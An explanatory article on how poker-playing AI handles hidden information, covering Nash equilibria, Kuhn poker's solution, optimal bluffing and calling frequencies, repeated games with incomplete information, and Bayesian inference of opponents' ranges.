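# Hidden Information, Inference and Bluffing in Poker-Playing AI

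## What is hidden in a poker game, and what counts as playing it well?

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on cards that their opponents cannot see. Game theorists have studied small versions of it since the 1920s as a model of how to act when each side knows something the other does not. Computer scientists later used it to test artificial intelligence. By 2019, Libratus and Pluribus, two programs by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, had beaten professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of the game.

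### The rules of Texas hold'em

Each player receives two private cards and tries to make the best five-card hand from those two and five shared public cards. Before the deal, two players must put bets into the pot, called the small blind and the big blind, with the big blind twice the size of the small one. There is a round of betting after the deal, and another after each of the flop (the first three public cards), the turn (the fourth) and the river (the fifth). A player who faces no bet can check, which costs nothing, or bet. A player who faces a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise by matching it and adding more. "No-limit" means that a bet may be as large as the player's whole stack of chips. If more than one player remains after the river betting, they show their cards in a showdown and the best hand wins the pot. If everyone else has folded, the last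 player wins the pot without showing any cards, so many private cards are never revealed.

Most people play hold'em at tables that seat six or more, but researchers studied the two-player form, heads-up, first. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, explain that this is because two players cannot collude, and no weak player can make a mediocre one's results look better than they should. In heads-up play, the dealer posts the small blind, acts first before the flop and last in every later round, and the two players swap seats after each hand. The format that researchers settled on, as *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* describes it, has a big blind of 100 chips and resets stacks to 20,000 chips at the start of every hand, so each hand is a new sample of the same game.

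### Chess, dice and hidden cards

Poker is a game of imperfect information, which means that at least one player cannot see part of the current state. Chess is a game of perfect information because both players can see the whole board and know everything that has happened on it. So is backgammon, despite its dice. *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (Guazzini and Vilone, 2009) explains that dice make the future uncertain until they land, whereas hidden cards make the present uncertain, and differently for each player. Poker has both kinds of uncertainty, since players don't know which cards will be dealt next or which cards their opponents hold.

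Hidden cards are much harder for a computer to handle than dice, and the size of the game is not the main obstacle. Heads-up limit hold'em, the variant with fixed bet sizes, has fewer possible states than checkers. Yet computers first beat poker professionals in a meaningful match 17 years after a program first won a game against the world checkers champion, according to Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*.

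### One hand, seen from both sides

In a heads-up hand that has reached the river, the public cards are K♠ 9♠ 7♦ 3♣ 2♥ and the pot holds 1,000 chips. Anna, who acts first, has Q♠ J♠. She needed one more spade to have five cards of one suit, but it never came, and she does not have a pair. Ben has K♦ 10♦, which gives him a pair of kings. He would win a showdown against Anna's actual hand but lose to many others she might have, such as 9♥ 9♦, which makes three nines.

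Ben can see seven cards, his own two and the five on the table. The other 45 can form 990 different two-card hands, so 990 states of the game look exactly alike to him. Together they make up his information set, the set of all game states that a player cannot tell apart when deciding. He has to do the same thing in all of them because he cannot know which one he is in. Bowling and colleagues count about 3.16 × 10^17 states in heads-up limit hold'em but only 3.19 × 10^14 decision points. The average is also about 990 states per decision point, because the great majority of states lie on the river.

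The 990 hands are not all equally likely. Anna has called bets on the flop and the turn, and she would have folded most of those hands by now. To keep the numbers small, suppose that only strong hands such as three nines and missed spade draws such as Q♠ J♠ remain, and that each group has a probability of one half. A list like this is called a range. It gives the probability of each hand a player might hold, based on the play so far. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) defines a range as following from a player's strategy, so anyone who knew exactly how Anna plays every hand could work out how likely she is to hold each one at this point.

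A strategy therefore has to cover every hand Anna could hold, not only the one she has. At every information set, it assigns a probability to each available action. If some of those probabilities lie between zero and one, the strategy is mixed. Suppose half of Anna's range is strong hands and half is missed draws. She might bet 1,000 chips with every strong hand, and toss a coin to decide whether to bet the same amount or check with a missed draw. Missed draws that bet would then make up a quarter of her range. If Ben knew this, he would conclude that a bet had a two-in-three chance of coming from a strong hand. If she checked, he would know she had missed.

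Anna's bet with Q♠ J♠ is a bluff, a bet or raise with a weak hand that gains only if a better hand folds. If Ben folds his kings, she collects 1,000 chips that a showdown would have given to him. If he calls, she loses the 1,000 she bet. With three nines she might instead slow-play, which means checking or just calling with a strong hand so that it looks weaker. She would check, hoping that Ben thinks she is weak and bets his kings. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in the founding treatise of game theory, described both motives for bluffing, quoted by Guazzini and Vilone as the desire to give a false impression of strength in weakness, and of weakness in strength. People disagree about whether a program that makes these bets deceives anybody. The definitions above don't settle this, because they refer only to cards, bets and folds, not to beliefs or intentions.

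### A strategy that cannot lose

The value of a poker bet, unlike that of a chess move, depends on how often the player would make it. If Anna bets only with her strongest hands, Ben can fold every time she bets, and those hands earn her nothing extra. Judging how well someone plays therefore means judging their whole strategy. The usual standard is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own.

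*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates equilibrium with Rock-Paper-Scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose each throw with probability one third. Any throw or mixture of throws against such a player wins, loses and ties equally often, for an average result of zero. A player who always throws Rock, however, can be beaten every time with Paper.

Rock-Paper-Scissors is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side wins the other loses. So is heads-up poker, as long as the house takes no fee. In such games, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average over an equal number of hands in each seat, whatever the opponent does. To see why, let *v* be the dealer's average winnings per hand when both players follow an equilibrium, so that the other player averages −*v*. If the other player switches to a different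 strategy, they cannot average more than −*v*, by the definition of equilibrium. Since the two results add up to zero, the dealer still averages at least *v*. By the same reasoning, an equilibrium player in the other seat averages at least −*v*. Over an equal number of hands in each seat, these two minimums cancel.

Alternating seats matters because the dealer has an advantage. Bowling and colleagues computed *v* for heads-up limit hold'em to within narrow bounds and found that, with a big blind of 100 chips, this advantage is worth nearly nine chips a hand. A flawless player who was never the dealer would lose steadily to an equally flawless opponent.

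The guarantee also does not extend to large winnings. Against someone who always throws Rock, the one-third player only breaks even on average, while a player who noticed the habit would switch to Paper and win every time. Equilibrium play does better in poker because opponents can make many real mistakes, such as folding the best possible hand, and the equilibrium player profits from them without trying to provoke them. But an equilibrium player still does not look for an opponent's weaknesses. Exploiting them means leaving the equilibrium, which can make the player exploitable in turn.

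### Why a third player spoils the guarantee

The argument above relied on there being a single opponent. If that opponent changes strategy and I lose chips as a result, the opponent must gain them, and in an equilibrium no player can gain by changing strategy alone. With two opponents, one can change strategy so that I lose chips to the other, and an equilibrium doesn't rule this out because the player who changed gains nothing.

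Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found this in a game with four cards, one card per player, a one-chip ante and a single bet. They worked out a family of equilibria by hand. In all of them, the second player loses an average of 1/48 of a chip per hand. But by betting more or less often with weak cards, the second player can move the first player's average loss anywhere between 1/48 and 1/32 of a chip, with the difference going to the third player. The first player's loss can therefore grow by half while all three players stay in equilibrium, and the first player can't prevent it.

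A further difficulty is that a game can have several equilibria, and the players may not have agreed on which to play. This doesn't matter in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Brown and Sandholm's counterexample for games with more players is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly.

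*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes the original version, which has three sellers and twelve spots laid out like the hours on a clock. If all three stand at different spots, each earns a dollar for every step to the nearest seller on each side, and the total is always $24. Stands at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock earn $8 each, and this is an equilibrium because no seller can earn more by moving alone. The same holds for 1, 5 and 9, and for 2, 6 and 10. Now suppose each seller plays their part in a different one of these equilibria, so that Alice goes to 12, Bob to 1 and Candy to 2. Alice and Candy earn $11 each, while Bob, between them, earns $2, the worst result the game allows.

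Neither example shows how much harm these effects do in a real six-player game, and nobody can compute an exact equilibrium of six-player hold'em to find out. For Pluribus, their six-player program, Brown and Sandholm dropped equilibrium as the goal and aimed to consistently beat strong human players. Playing well at larger tables is therefore judged by results, without the proof that supports equilibrium play, at least as an ideal, in heads-up poker.

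### Measuring how good a strategy is

Programs for full-sized poker only approximate an equilibrium. Exploitability measures how far off they are, as the extra amount a strategy loses to a worst-case opponent compared with an exact equilibrium strategy. For example, a Rock-Paper-Scissors player might throw Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. The worst-case opponent always throws Paper, winning half the games and losing a quarter, so the player's exploitability is a quarter of the stake per game. If the player always threw Rock, it would be the whole stake.

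In poker the customary unit is mbb/game, thousandths of a big blind won per hand. With a big blind of 100 chips, 1 mbb is a tenth of a chip. *Supplementary Materials for DeepStack* gives two useful reference points. A professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/game, which comes to 5 chips a hand or 5,000 chips over a thousand hands. A heads-up player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/game, or 75 chips a hand, the average of the two blinds. (Poker players themselves usually count big blinds per hundred hands; 10 mbb/game is one of those.)

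Win rates can be a poor guide to how exploitable a program is. After computing Cepheus, a nearly perfect strategy for limit hold'em, in 2014, Bowling and colleagues ran it against older programs. Hyperborean, a 2009 program from the University of Alberta, lost only about 19 mbb/game to Cepheus but would have lost about 441 to a worst-case opponent. Cepheus plays close to equilibrium and does not adapt to its opponents' weaknesses, so it left most of Hyperborean's unexploited. Cepheus's own exploitability is just under 1 mbb/game. Bowling and colleagues chose a threshold of 1 mbb/game because a person who played the perfect counter-strategy twelve hours a day for seventy years could still not show with 95% confidence that there was anything to exploit.

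It would take so long because of luck. The result of a single hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of around five big blinds, or 5,000 mbb, which is a hundred times the professional's target. A few winning evenings are therefore very little evidence that a person or a program plays well.

### Reading and being read

How Ben should respond to Anna's bet depends on her range, which depends on how she plays each of her hands. But Anna chose how to play them with Ben's likely reading in mind. According to Moravčík and colleagues, this circularity is why a poker position cannot simply be analysed on its own, as a chess position can. What an opponent's actions reveal depends on what the opponent knows about the player's cards, and so on what the player's own actions have already revealed.

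A poker player, human or machine, therefore has to learn as much as possible from the others' bets while revealing as little as possible with its own. Anna could easily reveal nothing by betting 1,000 chips with every hand in her range, and Ben would still think she was as likely to be weak as strong. But he would then call every time, because he would be risking 1,000 chips to win 2,000 on what amounts to a coin toss. Betting every hand therefore costs Anna chips, as does betting only her strong hands.

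## Why does good play include bluffs, and when is private information best left unused?

Anna's best mixture lies somewhere between betting every hand and betting only the strong ones. In a small enough game, anyone can work it out with pencil and paper. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Harold Kuhn remarked that people generally thought bluffing was a matter of psychology that mathematics couldn't explain. He then reduced poker to three cards and a single bet, and solved that game completely.

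### Three cards and one bet

Kuhn poker uses one jack, one queen and one king. Anna and Ben each put an ante of one chip into the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays face down. Anna acts first and can check or bet one chip. If she bets, Ben must fold or call. If she checks, Ben can also check, or he can bet one chip, in which case Anna must fold or call. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the showdown. Each hand ends with one player winning one chip from the other, or two if somebody called a bet.

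The game has only six deals and five betting sequences, yet Anna has 27 strategies that involve no randomness and Ben has 64. Kuhn began by removing choices that cannot help. Calling with a jack always loses, and folding a king gives up a sure win. If Anna checks and Ben has the king, he should bet, because he cannot lose. Neither player gains by betting a queen, because an opponent with the jack will fold and one with the king will call.

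Five decisions remain. Anna has to decide how often to bet a jack, how often to bet a king, and how often to call with a queen after she checks and Ben bets. Ben has to decide how often to bet a jack after Anna checks, and how often to call with a queen when she bets. If a player mixes two actions in equilibrium, both actions must earn the same on average, or the player would do better to drop one. Each player's probabilities therefore have to leave the other player indifferent between the actions that player mixes.

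Suppose Ben has the queen and Anna bets. Before the bet, she was equally likely to have the jack or the king. The pot now holds three chips, and Ben must pay one to call. Calling does exactly as well as folding if he wins one time in four. For that to happen, Anna must bet kings three times as often as jacks.

Now suppose Anna has the jack. If she checks, she loses her ante whatever happens next. If she bets, half the time Ben has the king and she loses two chips. The other half he has the queen, and she wins one chip if he folds and loses two if he calls. Her bet averages the same one-chip loss as a check when Ben calls with the queen one time in three. Similar reasoning about Anna's queen and Ben's jack settles the other two probabilities. If α is the probability that Anna bets a jack, the whole solution is:

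| Card | Anna, first action | Anna, facing a bet after checking | Ben, after a check | Ben, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bets with probability α | folds | bets with probability 1/3 | folds |
| Queen | checks | calls with probability α + 1/3 | checks | calls with probability 1/3 |
| King | bets with probability 3α | calls | bets | calls |

Anna can pick any α from 0 to 1/3, while Ben has only one equilibrium strategy. Kuhn proved that there are no other solutions. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026), a paper on choosing among equilibria, checked 40 of these equilibria by computer and found that the players could gain no more than about 10^-16 of a chip by switching strategies, which is rounding error.

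Whichever α she picks, Anna on average loses one chip with the jack, loses 1/3 of a chip with the queen, and wins 7/6 of a chip with the king. The three cards are equally likely, so she loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to her having to act first.

### What the bluff earns

The benefit of bluffing for Anna is easiest to see when α is 1/3. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on training poker programs to exploit weak play, uses this version as its standard equilibrium opponent. Anna always bets with a king and bets with a jack a third of the time, so when Ben has the queen and sees a bet, there is a 1/4 chance that she has the jack. If he calls, he wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two the rest of the time, so he loses one chip on average, the same as if he folds.

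Anna loses an average of one chip with the jack whether she bets or checks, so bluffing with it earns nothing by itself. Her bluffs help when she has the king, because they lead Ben to call with a third of his queens, which raises the average winnings of a king bet from 1 chip to 7/6. If Anna never bet a jack and Ben noticed, he would fold every queen and her king bets would earn only 1 chip. Earning a sixth of a chip less on a third of her hands would double her average loss from 1/18 to 1/9 of a chip per hand. Betting every jack would be even worse, because Ben would call with every queen and her average loss would grow to 5/18.

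Guazzini and Vilone quote two motives for bluffing from von Neumann and Morgenstern, the wish to appear strong when weak and the wish to appear weak when strong. Appearing strong when weak gains Anna no chips against an opponent who plays Kuhn's solution. It gains chips only if Ben folds queens more than two thirds of the time. Appearing weak when strong makes her kings profitable, and it works because Ben knows that she bluffs.

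Anna can also play without bluffing. If α is 0, she checks every card, including the king. Checking the king is called slow-playing. It earns her an average of 7/6 of a chip, the same as betting, because Ben bets a third of his jacks after a check and she calls.

Ben has no such alternative. Once Anna has checked, a check from him ends the hand, so he can win extra chips with a king only by betting it. Anna will not call those bets unless he sometimes bets a jack too. If he never bluffed, she could fold her queen to every bet, always bet her king, and win an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18.

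Anna's freedom to choose depends on the bet equalling the ante. With a king, she can win more than the ante either by betting and having Ben call with the queen, or by checking and having him bluff with the jack. When the bet equals the ante, he does each one time in three. If the bet is smaller than the ante, he calls with the queen more often than he bluffs with the jack, so Anna should always bet her king, and she then has to bluff at a fixed rate. If the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice as large, she should always check, while Ben still bluffs. At twice the ante or more, nobody bluffs, because a bet with the jack would face the king half the time and lose at least as much to it as it gained from the queen, even if the opponent always folded the queen. Neither player then wins anything on average.

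### How often to bluff and how often to call

The same reasoning gives a rule for bets and pots of any size. Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* derives it for a player who holds either a certain winner or a certain loser. The opponent knows how likely each is, but not which one the player holds. Anna was in nearly this position in the earlier hold'em hand, because Ben's pair of kings loses to all her strong hands and beats all her missed draws.

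Let P be the pot before the bet and b the bet. When Ben calls, he risks b to win P + b. If a fraction *f* of Anna's bets are bluffs, calling breaks even when *f*(P + b) = (1 − *f*)b, which gives *f* = b/(P + 2b). When Anna bluffs, she risks b to win P. If Ben calls with probability *c*, her bluff breaks even when (1 − *c*)P = *c*b, which gives *c* = P/(P + b). Friedman's *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971) stated the same calling rule.

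| Size of bet | Bluffs as a share of bets | How often the opponent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| The pot | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Twice the pot | 2/5 | 1/3 |

Kuhn's game fits the top row, because its antes make a pot of two chips and the bet is one. Anna holds the jack for a quarter of her bets. When she bets with it, Ben is equally likely to have the king, which he always calls with, or the queen, which he calls with a third of the time. He therefore calls two-thirds of her bets with the jack.

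In the hold'em hand, Anna bet the size of the pot, 1,000 chips, and a third of her bets were bluffs, which is the right proportion. Assuming the hand ends when she checks, she wins an average of 750 chips whatever Ben does. If he always folds, she wins 1,000 chips with the three quarters of her range that she bets. If he always calls, she wins 2,000 with half her range and loses 1,000 with a quarter of it. If she had bet only her strong hands, or bet everything, Ben could have held her to an average of 500.

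Anna could not follow this rule if more than two thirds of her range were strong, because even betting all her missed draws would give her too few bluffs. She should then bet every hand, and Ben should always fold.

Bigger bets allow more bluffs, and in this model Anna's average winnings never fall as her bet grows. Ferguson and Ferguson report an unpublished result by W. H. Cutler that she may as well always bet the maximum. They also warn against letting the size of a bet depend on the strength of the hand, because the opponent may be able to infer the hand's strength from the bet.

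With several rounds of betting, bluffs can make up most of the early bets. Ferguson and Ferguson assume that no later card changes who is winning, and that the player with the weak hand can give up after any round. If every bet is the size of the pot, then by their formulas a third of the bets are bluffs when one round remains, 5/9 when two remain and 19/27 when three remain. Anna abandons some of these bluffs as the rounds go on, so the share falls to a third by the last round. Ben calls half the time in each round. He folds to some of her early bets, even though most of them are bluffs, because calling one exposes him to the next.

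### Which weak hands to bluff with

Kuhn's deck has only one weak card, so Anna needs a random device to bet it a third of the time. With more cards, she also has to decide which of her weak hands to bluff with. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) gives an exact equilibrium of Kuhn's game for any deck of three or more cards. It also describes jack bets and king checks as "elements of deceptive behavior", although whether they deceive anyone depends on what counts as deception.

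In von Neumann's own model, each player receives a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins at showdown. Anna can check, which leads straight to a showdown, or bet a fixed amount, after which Ben folds or calls. Ferguson and Ferguson solve this game for a pot-sized bet in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. In their solution, Anna bets with any number above 7/9 or below 1/9 and otherwise checks, and Ben calls with any number above 5/9.

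These numbers agree with the general rule. Anna bluffs with 1/9 of all hands and bets for value with 2/9, so a third of her bets are bluffs. Hands above 1/9 beat all her bluffs, and Ben calls with half of them. Unlike in Kuhn's game, acting first is an advantage here, because Ben never gets a chance to bet. Anna's average profit is 1/9 of an ante.

Anna bluffs with her worst hands rather than mediocre ones because she gives up less by doing so. If she checks, a mediocre hand wins some showdowns, but a terrible one hardly ever does. The two are about equally good as bluffs, since all hands below 5/9 lose when Ben calls.

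Anna's strategy in this solution is a pure strategy, which means it fixes one action for each hand. She always bets when her number is 0.05 and never when it is 0.15. Ben cannot see her number, so her bluffs are as unpredictable to him as if she had tossed a coin. Norman (2012), in *Bluffing as a Mixed Strategy*, proves that von Neumann and Morgenstern's equilibrium disappears if Anna can choose between even two sizes of bet.

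Suppose Anna's equilibrium strategy uses only the larger bet size. Ben must then call small bets fairly often, or Anna would do better to bluff small with her worst hands. But then some of his calls must come from fairly weak hands, so Anna could make money by betting small with a good but not excellent hand that she would check in equilibrium. Norman shows that no calling rate deters both kinds of small bet.

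In 1959, Donald Newman proposed a pure solution for bets of any size. He matched each bet size to one strong hand and one weak hand, so that Ben would know Anna had one of the two but not which. Norman argues that this solution also fails, and repairs it by having all hands below 1/7 choose their bets at random. This objection is more technical, because it depends on what Ben should infer from one exact bet size when every exact size has probability zero. Over any small range of sizes, Newman's matching does produce the proportion of bluffs that the formula requires. The objection to von Neumann and Morgenstern's version is harder to avoid, since it requires only two bet sizes and real poker offers many.

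### A secret that lasts

In Kuhn poker, Anna's card matters for only one hand. A player who acts on private information loses more by revealing it if it will still matter in later rounds. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied this problem between 1965 and 1968 while researching arms control negotiations for the United States government. Aumann and Maschler's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995) collects the papers from this research.

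In their basic model, chance picks one of several games, and two players play it repeatedly. One player, Anna, knows which game it is, and the other, Ben, does not. Both see every action, but Ben does not see the payoffs, because they would reveal the game. Renault (2018), in a survey also called *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, explains the theory with three examples. In each, a fair coin decides between game *a* and game *b*. Anna chooses Top or Bottom in every round while Ben chooses a column, and whatever she wins, he loses.

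In one example, Ben's columns are Left and Right. Anna wins a chip in game *a* if she plays Top and he plays Left, and in game *b* if she plays Bottom and he plays Right. Every other combination pays nothing. (The payoff matrices are diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1).) If Anna plays Top in game *a* and Bottom in game *b*, she averages half a chip in the first round, because Ben has to guess which game they are in. But he can then infer the game from her action, and from the second round on he can choose the column that pays her nothing.

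Anna does better if she ignores what she knows and tosses a coin to choose between Top and Bottom in every round. She then averages a quarter of a chip per round, whatever Ben does, and is ahead of the obvious plan from the third round on. No strategy does better in the long run. If the game had a known last round, she should use her knowledge in that round, because Ben would have no later chance to exploit what her move revealed.

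If the chip is a penalty instead, Anna should use her information. She loses a chip in game *a* if Bottom meets Right, and in game *b* if Top meets Left, and all other combinations pay nothing. By playing Top in *a* and Bottom in *b*, she never loses anything. Ben learns the secret at once but cannot use it against her. If she hid it by tossing a coin to choose her move, she could lose an average of a quarter of a chip per round.

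### Revealing part of a secret

The remaining example gives Ben three columns. Each cell shows what Anna wins.

| Game and Anna's action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game *a*, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game *a*, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game *b*, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game *b*, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If Anna reveals which game they are playing, Ben plays Middle in *a* and Left in *b*, and she wins nothing. If she reveals nothing, he plays Right, and she still wins nothing because her gains in one game cancel her losses in the other.

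Anna can win a chip per round by revealing part of what she knows. In game *a* she picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and in game *b* she does the reverse. She chooses once, at the start, and repeats that action in every round. When Ben sees Top, he concludes that game *a* has a probability of 3/4. At these odds, Left would pay Anna an average of 3 chips, and Middle and Right would each pay an average of 1. Ben can't hold her below 1 because he isn't sure enough of the game to rely on Middle, but is sure enough that the payoffs from Right no longer cancel out.

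If Ben knows Anna's strategy, she cannot shift his beliefs in one direction on average. He starts by giving game *a* a probability of 1/2. Half the time he sees Top and moves to 3/4, and half the time he sees Bottom and moves to 1/4, so the average is still 1/2. This holds for any strategy he knows, because the cases where he sees Top and the cases where he sees Bottom together make up all the cases he started with. In general, an observer's posterior beliefs (those held after seeing an action), weighted by how likely each action is, average to the prior belief (the one held before).

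The same rule holds in Kuhn poker. When Ben has the queen, he starts with a probability of 1/2 that Anna has the jack. If α is 1/3, she bets two thirds of the time, and he lowers the probability to 1/4. She checks the other third of the time, and he then knows that she has the jack, because she would have bet a king. His average probability is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2, the probability he started with. Anna's bets can therefore make Ben think a king is more likely only if her checks make him think it is less likely.

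This is the only restriction on what Anna can make Ben believe. Given any set of beliefs that averages to the prior, she can choose probabilities for her actions that produce those beliefs. For each probability *p* that Ben might give to game *a*, let *u*(*p*) be the most that Anna can guarantee per round while revealing nothing more. How much she should reveal depends on the shape of the graph of *u*. In the three-column example, the graph has two peaks of height 1, at *p* = 1/4 and *p* = 3/4, and drops to 0 at 0, 1/2 and 1. Ben starts at *p* = 1/2. If Anna's actions move his belief to 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability, she earns 1 per round, the height of the straight line that joins the two peaks.

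Doing this for every starting belief means laying a string over the graph so that it bridges all the dips. Mathematicians call the result the concavification of *u*, the lowest curve on or above the graph that has no dips. Aumann and Maschler proved that its height at the prior equals what Anna can earn per round in the long run. In the example where she should hide everything, *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*) is a hill with no dips, so the string follows the graph. In the penalty example, *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*) is a single dip, so the string runs straight between the two ends, where Ben is certain of the game.

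Anna can't beat this by revealing her secret slowly. The more rounds there are, the less Ben's belief can move in an average round. Renault proves a bound which implies that, over 10,000 rounds, the probability Ben gives to game *a* shifts by at most half a percentage point per round on average. So in nearly all rounds Anna plays almost as if she did not know the secret, and she can earn hardly more than *u* at Ben's current belief.

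The theorem showed what was possible, but for a long time there was no practical method for achieving it. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) noted that nobody had yet studied algorithms for finding the optimal strategies, and set out to develop some. The result also depends partly on players caring about their long-run average. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) allow a wider range of goals, provided they depend only on long-run play. They show that the most the informed player can guarantee still follows the same curve. But the uninformed player may be unable to hold the informed player to that amount, so the game may have no single value.

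### Why poker players can use their cards

In these examples, the informed player's secret never changes, whereas poker players receive new cards every hand. *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information* (Renault, 2006) shows that if chance picks the game afresh before each round, the informed player can use the information every time, because what the opponent learns is out of date by the next round. In the example where Anna should hide everything, this change would raise her earnings from a quarter of a chip to half a chip per round.

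In intermediate cases, the secret sometimes changes and sometimes stays the same. What Ben has learned gradually becomes less useful, so Anna can use her information without revealing anything that helps him for long. Renault proves that such games have a value, but he could not compute it for one very simple example.

In hold'em, Anna's two cards stay the same for up to four rounds of betting, so what Ben learns from her bet on the flop still helps him on the river, but it is worthless once the hand ends. Even a perfect player therefore acts on their cards in every hand, mixing in only enough bluffs and slow-plays to limit what each bet reveals. But a player's strategy carries over from one hand to the next, and an opponent who sees enough showdowns can learn how often Anna bluffs. Knowing this does not help the opponent if she bluffs in the equilibrium proportion, but any other habit is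 a lasting secret that she gradually reveals as she plays.

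## How does an agent infer what its opponents hold?

To infer Anna's hand from her bets, Ben has to know or guess how likely she is to bet that way with each hand she could hold. Getting these probabilities right is much harder than the calculation that uses them, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### From a bet to a range

Suppose Anna and Ben have reached the river with 1,000 chips in the pot, and Ben gives Anna a 20% chance of a strong hand, 50% of a medium one and 30% of a weak one. He also thinks she would bet 500 chips with 90% of her strong hands, 20% of her medium hands and 40% of her weak hands. When she bets, Ben can update his estimates using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. He multiplies the probability of each type of hand by the chance that she would bet it, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

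| Anna's hand | Before the bet | Chance that she bets it | Product | After the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 45% |
| Medium | 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Weak | 30% | 0.4 | 0.12 | 30% |

The products add up to 0.40, which is how often Anna bets overall, and dividing each product by 0.40 gives the last column. Strong hands become more likely because she bets them more often than her overall rate. Weak hands stay at 30% because she bets them at that rate.

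Suppose Ben's hand beats only Anna's weak hands. By the calling formula, he breaks even against a half-pot bet if a quarter of her bets are bluffs. Here 30% are, so calling earns him an average of 100 chips. But if Anna never bets a weak hand, the same calculation gives 64% strong, 36% medium and 0% weak, and calling loses 500 chips every time. The cards and the bet are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from Ben's assumption about her habits.

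A much smaller error can also reverse the decision. Calling loses money if Anna bets fewer than about 31% of her weak hands, so Ben would be wrong to call if he thinks she bets 40% of them but she bets only 30%.

In a real hand of hold'em, Ben starts with 1,225 possible hands for Anna. He repeats the calculation after each of her actions, starting from his previous answer, so errors multiply. If he thinks she bets missed draws twice as often as she does on the flop, turn and river, then after three bets his odds of a missed draw, relative to a hand he judges correctly, will be eight times too high.

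### Learning how an opponent bets

Ben could estimate Anna's habits from the hands they have already played, but he sees her cards only at a showdown. If either player folds, he knows how she acted but not which cards she held.

*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) applies Bayes' rule to whole strategies as well as to hands. Suppose Ben thinks it equally likely that Anna bluffs as in the table or that she never bluffs. If he calls her bet and sees a weak hand, he knows that she bluffs. If he folds, her bet is still evidence that she bluffs, because she would bet 40% of the time if she bluffs and only 28% of the time if she doesn't. The probability that she bluffs rises from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.28), or about 59%.

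In general, the probability of a folded hand under a given strategy is a sum over all the cards the opponent might have held:

P(actions | strategy) = Σ P(cards) × P(actions | cards, strategy)

At a showdown, the sum reduces to the single term for the cards the opponent turned over. A folded hand is usually weaker evidence, but a program that ignored them would learn from a biased sample.

Vexbot, an earlier program by Darse Billings and colleagues, estimated its opponents' habits from observed frequencies. Southey and colleagues found that it could attribute to an opponent behavior that no possible strategy could produce, such as always having a winning hand to show. Vexbot would then fold nearly every time in certain situations, so it never saw the cards that would have corrected the mistake.

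Southey and colleagues compared the two methods in Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Their program started with 1,000 randomly chosen candidate strategies and had 200 hands to exploit its opponent. When the opponents came from the same random source as the candidates, the program won more than Vexbot, and two of its three versions reached a steady win rate within ten hands. Southey and colleagues acknowledge that this is the most favourable test possible. The program still became almost certain of a single candidate within 20 hands against an equilibrium player. With only 1,000 candidates, this may just mean that the others fit even worse.

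Full Texas hold'em has so many situations that a player almost never meets the same one twice, so a program has to generalize from one to another. For limit hold'em, Southey and colleagues had an expert reduce each strategy to a few numbers, including how often a player bluffs compared with the equilibrium rate. Evidence of bluffing in one hand then changes the program's predictions for many others. With this method, the program did about as well as Vexbot over 200 hands.

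In *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005) found that even in a very small game, a program could not learn to exploit an opponent fully in a small number of hands, though it could soon do better than equilibrium play. They also found that some equilibrium strategies reveal an opponent's habits faster than others. A player who has several to choose from, as Anna does in Kuhn poker, can therefore gather information while still playing an equilibrium strategy.

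### Assuming that the opponent plays well

A program can also assume that its opponents play the strategy it has computed for them. This requires no record of their past play, so the program can do this against a stranger from the first hand. Brown and Sandholm describe how Pluribus uses this approach. When it starts to plan from some point in a hand, it weights each combination of private cards by how likely the players would have been to reach that point with those cards under its computed strategies.

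These weights are wrong for an opponent who plays differently, but in a two-player game an equilibrium strategy is still safe. In Kuhn poker, if Anna always bets her kings and never bets her jacks, she loses on average 1/18 of a chip per hand to an equilibrium Ben, the same as she would if she bluffed correctly. Ben's calls with the queen lose chips to her kings, but he makes up the difference when she checks her jacks. This protection comes from the equilibrium strategy as a whole, and a program can lose it by planning the rest of a hand only for an opponent who plays as predicted.

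### The price of exploiting a habit

In Kuhn poker, if Anna never bets a jack, Ben earns an extra 1/18 of a chip per hand by folding every queen. But this makes him exploitable for 1/6 of a chip per hand, because if Anna notices, she can bet every jack and check every king, and win 1/9 instead of losing 1/18.

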